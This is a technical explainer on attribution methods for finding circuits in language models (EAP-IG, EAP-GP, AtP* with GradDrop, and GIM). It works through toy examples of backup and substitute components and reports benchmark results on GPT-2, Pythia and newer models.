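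$$s(u \to v) = (o_u - o_u')^\top\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla_{x_v} m\!\left(e' + \tfrac{j}{N}(e - e')\right).$$

A researcher computes it as follows:

1. Run both prompts and save every component's output, $o_u$ and $o_u'$.
2. Blend the two sets of embeddings, moving $1/N$ of the way towards the clean prompt each time.
3. Run the model on each blend and backpropagate from the output measure, saving the gradient at every component's input.
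4. Average the $N$ gradients at each input, and take the dot product with the change in the output of each earlier component.
5. Average the scores over prompt pairs and choose the edges.

The last blend is the clean prompt, and the sum does not include the corrupted prompt. With $N = 1$, the method is the same as EAP. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so computing the gradients takes five forward and backward passes, regardless of how many edges the model has.

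For the final step, they use a greedy search instead of a simple ranking. The search starts from the output and repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a component already in the circuit. This guarantees that every component has a route to the output. They then prune any component that receives nothing from the input.

Averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the output measure. KL divergence has zero gradient on the clean prompt, which rules it out for EAP, but its gradient is nonzero on the blends. Researchers using it don't have to designate right and wrong answers. However, according to *Beyond Patching*, KL divergence does not distinguish edges that push probability towards the right answer from edges that push it away.

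### Why the scores need not add up to the total

Only the embeddings move in a straight line. Later components compute their outputs from the blended embeddings, usually through nonlinear steps, so their outputs follow curves. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the full difference between the outputs at the two ends, without accounting for the curves.

Suppose that everything the output depends on passes through a set $C$ of components that do not feed one another. Let $o_u(\alpha)$ be the output of component $u$ at point $\alpha$ on the path, and $g_u(\alpha)$ the gradient with respect to it. The chain rule gives the true total:

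$$m(e) - m(e') = \sum_{u \in C} \int_0^1 g_u(\alpha)^\top \frac{do_u}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

With many steps, EAP-IG instead gives

$$\sum_{u \in C} \left(\int_0^1 g_u(\alpha)\, d\alpha\right)^{\!\top} (o_u - o_u').$$

The first expression averages, along the path, the product of the gradient and the speed at which the component's output moves. The second averages the two separately and then multiplies the averages. The difference between the expressions is the covariance of the gradient and the speed along the path, which is zero if each output moves linearly or if the gradient is constant. Otherwise, the scores from the second expression need not sum to the total.

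The gap appears even with a single component. Let the input $x$ go from 0 to 1, let $a = x^2$, and let the output be $y = a^2$. The output rises by 1, and all of this change passes through $a$. At the point $x = \alpha$ on the path, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $2a = 2\alpha^2$, which averages 2/3 over the path, so EAP-IG gives $a$ a score of 2/3. The score is too low because $a$ changes fastest near the end of the path, where the gradient is also largest, but EAP-IG averages the gradient uniformly over the path.

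Interpolating the activations themselves avoids this error. Hanna and colleagues describe a variant that does so for one sublayer at a time, such as all the heads in a layer. The scores in that sublayer then sum to the effect of patching all of it. This variant takes more compute the deeper the model is, though, and they found that its circuits were about as faithful as those from EAP-IG.

### The scores in examples A and B

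In example A, $y = a + b - ab$. If $a$ and $b$ both move linearly from 0 to 1, with $a = b = \alpha$, the gradient with respect to $a$ is $1 - b = 1 - \alpha$. This falls linearly from 1 to 0, so it averages 1/2. By symmetry, each component gets a score of 1/2, and the two scores sum to the total change of 1.

The published formula includes the clean end of the path and leaves out the corrupted end, so it approaches this value from below. With $N$ steps, each component gets $(N-1)/(2N)$, which is 0 for EAP, where $N=1$, 0.4 for five steps, and close to 1/2 as $N$ grows.

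A researcher would now keep both components, so for selecting a circuit the averaged scores are better than EAP's zeros. But they still wrongly predict that removing one component costs 1/2. Two quite different rules produce the same scores:

| Rule | Path-averaged scores | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes, $y = a + b - ab$ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
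| Independent, $y = (a+b)/2$ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both needed, $y = ab$ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

In all three cases the score is the component's own effect plus half of the interaction:

$$s_a = E(a) + \tfrac{1}{2} I(a,b).$$

This gives $0 + \tfrac12$ for the substitutes, $\tfrac12 + 0$ for the independent pair and $1 - \tfrac12$ when both are needed. With more components, an interaction among $k$ of them splits into $k$ equal shares if they all move linearly together and the output is linear in each one when the others are fixed. The interaction cannot be recovered from the shares.

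The equal split also depends on the path. If $a$ moved first and $b$ second, $a$ would get 1 and $b$ would get 0, which also sum to 1. If only $a$ moved while the rest of the model stayed on the clean prompt, its score would be exactly the effect of patching it, which is 0. EAP already gives this exact value, so EAP-IG's 1/2 is not a better estimate of the effect of a single patch. EAP-IG gives 1/2 because both components move at once.

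In example B, the input $u$ and the primary $a$ move linearly from 0 to 1, and the backup is $b = u(1-a)$. The gradient of $y = a + b$ with respect to $a$, including the effect of $a$ through the backup, is $1 - u = 1 - \alpha$. The primary therefore gets a score of 1/2, where EAP gave it 0. The backup gets 0 however many steps the researcher uses, because the formula multiplies by the difference between its activations on the two prompts, and both are 0.

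The backup does become active along the path, where its activation is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which rises to 1/4 halfway and then returns to 0. Tracking how the activation actually changes would not help either, because the rise and the fall cancel.

The edge scores are more informative, but they still leave the backup out:

| Edge in example B | EAP | EAP-IG, many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Input to primary | 0 | 1/2 |
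| Input to backup | 0 | 1/2 |
| Primary to backup | −1 | −1/2 |
| Primary to output | 1 | 1 |
| Backup to output | 0 | 0 |

Unlike EAP, EAP-IG finds the edge that feeds into the primary, so its circuit is faithful. A greedy search would still omit the backup, because it can reach the backup only through the backup's edge to the output, and that edge scores 0.

Averaging therefore corrects for saturation, as in the function of one variable, and can give some credit to components whose effects hide one another. But it spreads an interaction over the components involved, and the resulting scores cannot represent the interaction.

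### Hanna's experiments on GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact edge patching on six tasks. They looked for circuits that used 1–2% of the 32,491 edges in their graph of GPT-2 small and recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They measured faithfulness on the same scale as MIB, so 1 means that a circuit matches the model.

| Task | Example | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
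| IOI | "John gave a bottle of milk to" → "Mary" | EAP and EAP-IG level off near 0.6, exact patching passes 0.8 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" → "she" | All pass 0.8, with exact patching ahead in smaller circuits |
| Years | "from the year 1741 to the year 17" → above 41 | EAP-IG ahead of EAP by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capitals | "Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania" | EAP-IG ahead of EAP by at least 0.2 at every size |
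| Agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" → "are" | EAP fails completely until 1,000 edges, EAP-IG does not |
| Categories | "diamonds, and other" → "gems" | At 2,000 edges, EAP is halfway and EAP-IG with KL divergence recovers everything |

On the agreement task, EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP too low, although the circuit does not work without that edge. Nanda had found attribution patching unreliable for the same MLP. Many heads in EAP's circuits also received no input, and pruning removed the whole circuit at 100 and 200 edges.

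EAP-IG's top 50 or so edges, on which a faithful circuit mainly depends, overlapped more with those from exact patching than EAP's did. Its scores also had a higher linear correlation with exact patching, above 0.8 on every task. However, its errors in estimating single patches were about as large as EAP's, and its ranking of all edges agreed less well with exact patching, so its advantage did not come from consistently smaller errors.

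On the category task, neither circuit based on exact patching scores did as well as EAP-IG with KL divergence. This would be odd if the exact effects of individual patches were the ideal scores, but it could happen if moving everything together captures something about joint patching. Hanna and colleagues suggest instead that EAP-IG may have missed important heads that work against the right answer, and faithfulness alone is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

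Hanna and colleagues also tested how many steps the method needs. On three tasks, 3 to 50 steps gave similar results, although Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 for approximating the integral. Hanna and colleagues suggest that finding circuits may not require an accurate integral, and that a clean prompt is much closer to its corrupted partner than a photograph is to a black image.

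A simpler baseline, which averages the gradients on just the clean and corrupted prompts, did as well as EAP-IG on every task except agreement. In example A that average is $(0 + 1)/2 = 1/2$, which equals the full integral because the gradient changes at a constant rate. Much of EAP-IG's improvement over EAP may therefore come from using the gradients on both prompts.

### Overlap with reference circuits

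Earlier studies, including the one that introduced EAP, judged a method by how many parts of a hand-found circuit it recovered. Hanna and colleagues showed that this measure can mislead, because a few missing edges can disable a circuit that otherwise looks right. They took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit, and its faithfulness was 0%. The equivalent circuit for the year task reached 51%.

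Overlap was also an unreliable guide to how faithful one task's circuit was when run on another task. Overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated, at 0.86 for nodes, but mostly because nearly identical circuits work on each other's tasks and unrelated ones do not. For circuits between these extremes, overlap predicted little. The circuits for capitals and categories had an overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all the nodes in either), but the category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, while the capital circuit had only 0.2 on categories.

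Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful circuit may be incomplete. They did not test completeness, meaning whether the circuit still matches the model under further ablations, because such tests require a lot of computation and it is unclear which ablations to choose.

### Results on MIB

The MIB benchmark tested EAP-IG on newer models as well. On IOI, with corrupted prompts supplying the patched values, the scores were:

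| Model | CPR, EAP | CPR, EAP-IG | CMD, EAP | CMD, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.20 | 1.85 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.26 | 1.63 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 1.29 | 3.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.85 | 2.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

EAP-IG had a higher CPR than EAP in all 11 combinations of model and task. On CMD, which measures how closely a circuit matches the model, EAP-IG was better in four combinations, equal in four and worse in three. It ranked best on average in the benchmark by both measures, but its advantage is clearest in finding circuits that perform well.

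Exact edge patching was best on IOI in GPT-2 small but had a CMD of 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG had 0.02, possibly because the exact method is slow and so ran on fewer examples, or because it also scores every edge separately.

MIB also includes a small model trained to contain a known IOI circuit. Methods are scored on this model by the probability that they rank a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge from outside it. EAP, which uses the plain gradient, scored 0.73. Interpolating the embeddings, as EAP-IG does, gave no advantage, with a score of 0.71, but the slower variant that interpolates activations scored 0.81.

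### EAP-GP and the choice of path

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that saturation also affects EAP-IG. For an edge in the IOI task, they found that the gradient stayed near zero along the first and last fifths of the straight path and varied only in between. They attribute the saturation to the path, which does not take the model into account.

Their method, EAP-GP, chooses the path as it goes. It starts from the clean activation, $\gamma_0 = o_u$, and takes steps that bring the model's output $G$ closer to its output with the corrupted activation:

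$$g_j = \nabla_{\gamma_j} \big\| G(\gamma_j) - G(o_u') \big\|^2, \qquad \gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|}.$$

The score is still the full difference $o_u - o_u'$ times the average gradient, but the average is now taken along the new path. Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested EAP-GP on six datasets with GPT-2 small, and also on GPT-2 medium and XL. At equal circuit size, its circuits were more faithful than those from earlier gradient methods, by up to 17.7% on a single dataset. Their overlap with hand-found circuits was comparable or better.

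The diagnosis is less convincing than the results. The output does not change along a flat stretch, so that stretch contributes nothing to the integral and a zero gradient there is correct. Flat stretches do waste steps, which could matter when there are only five. If it did, more steps would help, but Hanna and colleagues saw little change between 3 and 50.

The new score also lacks the justification for integrating. A true integral along a curved path weights each gradient by the movement at that point, whereas EAP-GP weights them all by the straight-line difference. Its scores therefore need not sum to the total, even where activations move freely. The update rule also doesn't guarantee that the path ends at the corrupted activation. In example A, the path cannot begin because the gradient is zero at the clean point for both components, so the first step would divide zero by zero. Gradients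 in real networks are rarely exactly zero, but a new path still gives each component only a single number.

### Newer models and a method without corrupted prompts

A circuit can also be faithful without being specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used EAP-IG to extract circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The circuits were stable across examples. For the typical model and task, components that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits made up 88.6% of each circuit. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit.

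General-purpose MLPs explain much of this. In the two Gemma-2 models, MLPs made up more than 93% of the EAP-IG circuits. Changing the scoring rule altered the circuits more than changing the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components, while the circuits that EAP-IG and relevance patching, which uses a modified backward pass, found for the same task shared only 23%.

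*Beyond Patching* compares EAP-IG with its own method, Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which needs no corrupted prompts. SCA takes 100 examples of a task, with five paraphrases of each, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. It then looks for directions that these gradients share and ranks heads by how much each contributes to those directions. The experimenters tested a ranking by corrupting the top heads together and measuring how quickly the behaviour disappeared.

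Neither SCA nor EAP-IG was always better across twelve tasks in GPT-2 small. SCA did better with the first ten heads on four tasks, including capitals and gender bias. On three others, EAP-IG removed about 80% of the behaviour with 5 to 15 heads, while SCA needed 20 to 40.

On IOI, the top ten heads ranked by SCA and by EAP-IG all belonged to the circuit found by hand. SCA ranked the name movers higher, with an average position of 2.3, compared with 6.3 for EAP-IG. Further down the rankings, EAP-IG and related methods recovered more of the induction and duplicate-token heads. Their average precision over all 26 heads was between 0.86 and 0.89, compared with 0.69 for SCA and about 0.18 for a random order. But average precision combines all seven roles, so it does not show how well each method recovers the backup heads.

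## AtP*: attention correction and gradient dropout

EAP-IG reduces the error from saturation by averaging gradients over several blends of the clean and corrupted prompts. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching (AtP) also gives important components low scores when attention is saturated or when a component's positive and negative effects nearly cancel. Their method, AtP*, keeps AtP's single clean gradient and corrects it in both situations.

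AtP* focuses on these false negatives because it uses the scores only to decide which components to patch exactly, working down from the top of the ranking in a second step called verification. A component that scores too high wastes one patch, but one that scores too low can require many extra patches. If the component with the tenth-largest effect ranks 2,000th, finding the top ten takes 2,000 patches, and the researcher has no way of knowing when to stop.

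### Recomputing the attention weights

A query or key affects the output only through the attention weights, so AtP can miss its effect where the softmax's gradient is close to zero. In Pythia-12B, patching many of the queries and keys that AtP ranked far too low changed the attention weights a great deal.

The correction recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after it. Let $w$ be the weights that one query gives to each position in the clean run, and let $g$ be the gradient of the output measure with respect to those weights. To score the query, the researcher combines the corrupted query with the clean keys and applies the softmax, which gives new weights $w'$. The score is

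$$s(\text{query}) = \sum_k (w_k - w'_k)\, g_k.$$

In the earlier example, a head splits its attention between two positions. A patch lowers the first weight from 0.998 to 0.002, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.03. If moving all the attention from the first position to the second would lower the logit difference by 2, AtP gives the query a score of 0.06, and the corrected score is 1.99.

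Keys take more work, because patching one key changes the weights of every query that can attend to it. The score of the key at position $t$ is therefore a sum over queries:

$$s(\text{key}_t) = \sum_q \left(w^{q} - w^{q,t}\right)^\top g^{q},$$

where $w^q$ are the clean weights of query $q$ and $w^{q,t}$ are its weights after the patch. Computing this directly for a prompt of $T$ tokens means recomputing up to $T$ weights for each of $T$ queries and $T$ keys, so the work grows with $T^3$.

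Kramár and colleagues avoid most of this work by using a property of the softmax. Patching one key changes only one of a query's match scores, so all the other weights keep their proportions. If the match score changes by $\Delta z_t$, the new weight at position $t$ is

$$w'_t = \sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{w_t}{1-w_t} + \Delta z_t\right),$$

and this query's contribution to the key's score is

$$\frac{w_t - w'_t}{1 - w_t}\,\left(g_t - w^\top g\right).$$

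The product $w^\top g$ is the same for every key, so it needs computing only once per query, and the total work grows only as $T^2$. Correcting all the queries and keys in a model takes less computation than two forward passes. The method still linearises the model's later steps, so a corrected score can be wrong if those steps respond nonlinearly to the head's new output.

### Effects that nearly cancel

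If a component's direct and indirect effects are large and have opposite signs, a small error in estimating either can hide their sum. Suppose the direct effect is 12.2 and the indirect effect is −11.2, so patching the component lowers the output measure by 1. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 9%, the two estimates cancel and the component scores about 0.

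GradDrop is the remedy. The researcher sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, continues the backward pass and rescores every component. This removes all the routes to the output that pass through that layer, as if the layer's output stayed at its clean value whatever happened before it. The researcher repeats this for each of the model's $L$ layers and combines the results:

$$s_{\text{GD}} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |s_\ell|.$$

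Here $s_\ell$ is the component's score with layer $\ell$ dropped. The researcher averages $s_{\text{GD}}$ over prompt pairs. Dropping the component's own layer always gives a score of 0, so the sum is divided by $L-1$. A component with only a direct effect then has the same score as under AtP, apart from its sign.

In the example above, suppose the whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Dropping that layer leaves the direct effect of 12.2, and every other term is about 0. Pythia-12B has 36 layers, so the component would score $12.2/35 \approx 0.35$. This is well below the true effect of 1, but high enough to distinguish the component from the many neurons that do almost nothing.

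GradDrop rarely makes a good score much worse. If a component acts through $k$ later layers, its score doesn't change when GradDrop drops any of the $L-k-1$ layers that are neither among those $k$ nor its own. Its GradDrop score is therefore at least $(L-k-1)/(L-1)$ times its AtP score. The score can increase a lot only if effects along different routes through the model largely cancel, and Kramár and colleagues doubt that this would often more than triple a score. They present this as an intuition and rely on their experiments to support it.

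Gradient dropout requires $L$ backward passes instead of one. Dropping a layer does not change the gradients in the layers after it, so reusing those gradients reduces the computation to the equivalent of $(L+1)/2$ full backward passes. For Pythia-12B, that is 18.5 backward passes per prompt pair, which take about as much compute as 37 forward passes.

### Experiments on Pythia

Kramár and colleagues tested four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored each attention head's query, key, value and output separately in one set of experiments, and individual MLP neurons in another. In both, they scored each component separately at each token position. The prompts included one IOI pair, one factual pair (which country Barcelona is in and which country Beijing is in) and one pair of unrelated text passages. They also averaged scores over 120 IOI pairs and over 100 pairs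 in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an".

They measured each method by its cost of verified recall, the number of forward passes needed to compute the scores and then verify components in ranked order until the $K$ components with the largest true effects have all been found. A perfect ranking would take $K$ passes. They compared AtP and AtP* with patching components in random order and with three methods that patch groups of components.

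AtP needed much less compute than the alternatives, and AtP* needed even less to find the most important components. For attention in Pythia-12B on the factual pair, most of AtP*'s improvement over AtP came from recomputing the softmax. AtP* did much better when the target was 90% of the top components instead of all of them, so few false negatives remained. The methods were only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages, so their success did not depend on carefully matched prompts.

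GradDrop gave higher ranks to some neurons that AtP had ranked far too low, but its extra backward passes add compute to every search, even when AtP has made no such errors. AtP* could therefore look worse than AtP with the attention correction alone on a measure that averages compute over many values of $K$.

To check that cancellation caused the neurons' low scores, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. Among neurons with any direct effect, the median ratio was 0.77. For the three neurons whose low scores GradDrop most clearly corrected, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two are good evidence of cancellation, because a direct effect can be several times the total only if an indirect effect opposes it. The third neuron has no direct effect. Its indirect effects might cancel one another, but this ratio cannot show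 whether they do.

GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged scores over many prompts. Near-cancellation tends to depend on the prompt pair, so a component that AtP misses on one pair usually gets a reasonable score on others. The paper therefore recommends the full AtP* for single prompt pairs. For many prompts, it recommends AtP with the attention correction for attention components and plain AtP for neurons.

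Averaging helps only when the effects cancel by chance in the estimate. If a backup actually compensates for a primary on every prompt, as in example B, the two effects always cancel.

Nearly all of these results are for noising. On the IOI prompts, AtP* was notably worse at estimating the effects of denoising, and Kramár and colleagues had no satisfactory explanation.

### Later tests and uses

Zhang and colleagues later tested GradDrop on the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B. They ranked the neurons in a layer with GradDrop, patched the top 256 exactly and kept the AtP estimates for the rest. They compared this with ranking by plain AtP and patching from the top. They measured error as the sum of absolute errors over all neurons in a layer, divided by the sum of the neurons' absolute effects.

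| Task | Plain AtP ranking: error | Time per layer | GradDrop ranking: error | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1.292% | 2.61 s | 1.286% | 3.46 s |
| Facts | 1.725% | 1.29 s | 1.721% | 2.69 s |
| Agreement | 0.909% | 1.67 s | 0.898% | 2.62 s |

GradDrop reduced the error by at most about 1% and took longer on every task. This agrees with the finding that few neurons need GradDrop, but an average over more than 14,000 neurons is a poor way to detect a few large omissions. The test also leaves out the attention correction, which does not apply to neurons.

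Zhang and Wang trace most of AtP's error to later layers and criticise AtP* for relying on local curvature. In their experiments, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own nonlinearity, and correcting AtP with the local curvature produced errors above 750%. However, they did not run AtP*, whose attention correction recomputes one nonlinear step exactly rather than estimating curvature. They are right that this correction still treats all later steps as linear, but their criticism does not apply to GradDrop, which changes how gradients pass through entire later layers.

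Researchers who cite the paper do not always use its corrections. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites it for scoring components by attribution patching, but describes averaging gradients between two prompts as the way to improve the scores. There is also an independent PyTorch implementation of AtP*, *atp star*.

Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out when scoring edges. Edge scores already separate the routes by which a component affects the output, so opposing effects appear on different edges. They keep the attention correction for edges into queries and keys, and add a similar one for edges into MLPs, where the activation function can also saturate.

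### GradDrop on example B

Suppose the primary $a$ of example B is in layer 1 of a two-layer model and the backup $b = u(1-a)$ is in layer 2.

| Gradient set to zero | Score of $a$ | Score of $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| None (AtP) | $1 \times (1-1) = 0$ | $0 \times 1 = 0$ |
| Through layer 1 | 0 | $0 \times 1 = 0$ |
| Through layer 2 | $1 \times 1 = 1$ | 0 |
| GradDrop score | $(0 + 1)/1 = 1$ | 0 |

Dropping layer 2 removes the route through the backup, so the primary's direct effect no longer cancels and its score rises from 0 to 1. The backup's score stays at 0 because its activation is 0 on both prompts, and GradDrop changes only the backward pass. No change to the gradient can raise that score. Finding the backup would require a forward run in which the primary is missing and $u$ is still 1.

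The rise from 0 to 1 also depends on the model having only two layers. With $L$ layers, only one of the $L-1$ useful terms is nonzero, so the primary's score is $1/(L-1)$. In a 12-layer model like GPT-2 small that is about 0.09, so any component with an ordinary effect of 0.1 would rank higher. Splitting the backup across several later layers does not change the score. With four equal backups, four terms are 1/4 each, and the sum is still 1.

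GradDrop also adds little to the score when the backup is imperfect. If the backup restores 70% of the output, the primary's AtP score is 0.3. In a 12-layer model, dropping the backup's layer gives a score of 1, and dropping any of the ten other layers that count toward the average gives 0.3, so the GradDrop score is $(1 + 10 \times 0.3)/11 \approx 0.36$.

We also can't tell from a higher score why the effects cancelled. If layer 2 instead erased the primary's output, with $b = -a$, dropping that layer would again give the primary a score of 1. The erasing component would also score 1, because GradDrop takes absolute values. The two scores would sum to 2, although patching both components changes nothing. A sum of GradDrop scores therefore can't be used as the effect of patching a set of components, even when all the gradients are exact.

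#### Active substitutes

In example A, where $y = a + b - ab$, the result depends on where the saturation happens. Suppose $a$ and $b$ write to the residual stream in layers 1 and 2, and layer 3 reads both and writes $-ab$. Dropping layer 3 leaves $a$ and $b$ each with a gradient of 1, so in a three-layer model both score 1/2. But if the output saturates after the last layer, for example in the softmax that turns logits into probabilities, there is no layer to drop and both scores stay at 0.

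GradDrop can therefore recover both substitutes when both are active, but only the primary when the backup is dormant. Gong and colleagues found that GradDrop ranked the backup name movers in the IOI circuit hardly better than plain AtP did.

#### Verification undoes the gain

A researcher who follows GradDrop with verification would discard the primary in example B and both components in example A, because their exact single effects are 0. This is correct by the standard that Kramár and colleagues set, since AtP* is meant to find components with large single effects. By that standard, the raised scores are false positives, which verification is meant to remove.

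Kramár and colleagues say that researchers can skip verification if false positives don't matter to them. In example B, skipping verification would keep the primary in the circuit if its score were high enough, but the circuit would still lack the backup.

#### Scoring queries separately

Splitting a head into smaller parts can sometimes expose a dormant backup. Suppose the backup in example B is a head whose keys and values carry $u$ and whose query carries $1-a$. The query is 0 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. Patching only the query into the clean run, where $u$ is still 1, activates the backup and raises the output from 1 to 2, an effect of −1.

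Plain AtP also gives the query this score, and verification would confirm it. The query has a single effect even though the head's output has none. This works only if the signal that suppresses the backup arrives through a different input from the information the backup would copy. The negative score could also mislead a researcher into thinking that the head makes the right answer less likely.

### What the measure of importance leaves out

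Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that exact patching undervalues a component when later components compensate for its loss. They expect GradDrop to reduce the problem somewhat, because one of its terms omits the later components' response. In Example B, GradDrop helps with the primary, provided the result is not then verified by exact patching, but it does not help with the backup.

The AtP* paper questions whether a search needs to find components with large direct effects but small total effects. A researcher can calculate every component's direct effect with little compute and without AtP. But direct effects cannot replace patching, because they miss every component that only prepares information for others, including everything at earlier token positions. They would also miss the backup in example B, which writes nothing to the output while the primary is present.

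Averaging over prompts also misses components that matter a great deal on only a few prompts, for example because they respond to one particular name. Kramár and colleagues saw a few of these in the IOI data. Such components have a small average effect, so they get low scores. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the task as a whole or each individual answer.

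The evaluation also tests only how well AtP* ranks components. Kramár and colleagues did not test how closely its scores match the true effect sizes, how many false positives it produces, or whether it finds the same components as earlier manual studies. A good ranking is enough for choosing what to patch next, but adding scores together requires accurate sizes.

### The subset-sampling diagnostic

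Even with both corrections, AtP* may miss components, and verifying all of them would defeat its purpose. Kramár and colleagues therefore offer a statistical check on the components outside the top $K$. It works as follows:

1. Set aside the components with high scores, and draw random sets from the rest, including each component with probability $p$.
2. Patch each set as a whole and record the effect.
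3. For each component, subtract the average effect of the sets without it from the average effect of the sets with it.
4. Use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages whose variances may differ, to find the smallest threshold $\theta$ for which the data rule out any single effect of size $\theta$ or more.

The result is a statement such as "with 99% confidence, no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect larger than $\theta$". The null hypothesis is that an important component is still missing, whereas a null hypothesis usually states that there is no effect. Checking many prompts takes little compute, because each random set can use a different prompt pair.

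The third step relies on additivity, which fails in example A. A set that contains $a$ has an effect of 1 if it also contains $b$, which happens with probability $p$, and 0 otherwise. A set without $a$ always has an effect of 0. The estimate for $a$ is therefore

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 - 0 = p,$$

and by symmetry the estimate for $b$ is also $p$. Example B gives the same result, because its single and joint effects are the same. So if both components are among those sampled, the diagnostic does register the dormant backup, which GradDrop cannot do.

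But the signal is small. Kramár and colleagues chose $p$ from 0.01 and 0.03, because larger values consistently did worse in early trials. If a pair accounts for the entire output, each member's estimate would be only 0.01 or 0.03. At $p = 0.01$, only one set in 10,000 contains both members, so there is a 90% chance that none of 1,000 sets will contain the pair. At $p = 0.03$, the chance is still 41%. Larger groups are even harder to detect. If any one of three components is enough, each gets an estimate of $p^2$, or 0.0001 at $p = 0.01$.

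Raising $p$ would strengthen the signal from the pair, and at $p = 1/2$ each member would get 1/2, the same as under EAP-IG. But setting $p = 1/2$ would also patch half of the sampled components at once, so each component's estimate would include half of its interactions with the others. These interactions are errors for the diagnostic's stated purpose, since the true single effects of $a$ and $b$ are 0. A low threshold correctly bounds the effect of any one missing component alone, but a researcher could easily misread it as a bound on the missing components' combined effect.

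The first step can also separate a pair. In example B, GradDrop may place the primary in the top $K$, which removes it from the random sets. The backup then never appears in a set with the primary, so its estimate is 0 for every value of $p$. If verification then discards the primary, the search rejects both components, with the correct, high-confidence result that neither has a large effect on its own.

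Patching fixed blocks of components, one of the competing methods in the Pythia experiments, has a similar problem. If $a$ and $b$ are in the same block, patching the block has an effect of 1, so the method examines that block first. It then patches the block's components one at a time to find which is responsible, and measures an effect of 0 for each.

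## Changing the backward pass to imitate joint removal

To expose effects that cancel each other, GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, which takes a backward pass for every layer. Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM; Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) needs only one backward pass. It changes the rules of backpropagation to bring the scores closer to the effect of removing several things together.

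### Substitutes inside one attention head

GIM starts from a kind of substitution within a single head, which Edin and colleagues call attention self-repair. Suppose a head gives three positions attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If a researcher removes the first position's match score, the softmax moves that weight to the second position, whose value is also 1, so the output doesn't change. Removing only the second score doesn't change it either. Removing both moves all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. As in example A, each single effect is 0 and the joint effect is 1.

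The gradient is also close to zero. Let $z_k$ be the match score for position $k$, $w_k$ its attention weight, and $g_k$ the gradient of the output measure $m$ with respect to that weight. Raising one match score raises its own weight and lowers all the others:

$$\frac{\partial w_k}{\partial z_j} = w_k\,(\mathbb{1}[k=j] - w_j).$$

The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k g_k \frac{\partial w_k}{\partial z_j} = w_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k w_k\, g_k\Big).$$

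The bracket is the difference between what position $j$ contributes per unit of weight and the weighted average over all positions. If every position with a substantial weight has about the same $g_k$, the average is close to that value, so the bracket is close to zero for those positions. For the remaining positions, $w_j$ is close to zero. All the match scores therefore have gradients near zero, and earlier components get almost no credit for determining where the head attends.

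The gradient's accuracy here depends on what the researcher is scoring. Patching the key at one position has no effect, so a score of 0 is exact, and only a joint patch reveals the key's role. But EAP treats a head's keys at all positions as one destination. If corrupting a single edge into those keys sends the head's attention to the third position, an exact patch of that edge lowers the output by 1, while the gradient still predicts 0. The attention correction in AtP* does not help with this edge, because it recomputes the softmax for one key at a time. The correction works for a query, which affects all three match scores at once.

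### Three changes to the gradient

GIM changes only the gradient that EAP multiplies by the change in activation. The forward pass and the EAP formula stay the same, so GIM takes about as much computation as EAP.

The first change is to recompute the softmax at a temperature of 2 during the backward pass. This means halving the match scores before applying the softmax, so the new weights are proportional to the square roots of the old ones. In the idealised example this would do nothing, because the square root of 0 is 0, but a real softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0. Suppose the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. At a temperature of 2 they become about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066. With these weights, the formula gives a gradient of 0.031 for each of the first two match scores, up from 0.005.

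If a patch lowers both of those match scores by 5, the output falls by 0.59. The plain gradient predicts a fall of 0.05, and the adjusted gradient comes closer with 0.31. But if the patch lowers only one of the scores by 5, the output falls by just 0.01, and the adjusted gradient's prediction of 0.15 is less accurate than the plain gradient's.

The second change freezes layer normalisation by treating its divisor as a constant. The gradient then leaves out the rescaling that partly makes up for a removed component.

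The third change is to halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. A transformer does this when it multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values, and many newer models also do it in their MLPs, where one set of activations gates another. Suppose two factors, 12 and 15, have a product of 180. Setting either or both to 0 lowers the product by 180. The plain gradient gives each factor a score of 180, for a total of 360, and halving the gradient reduces the total to the correct 180.

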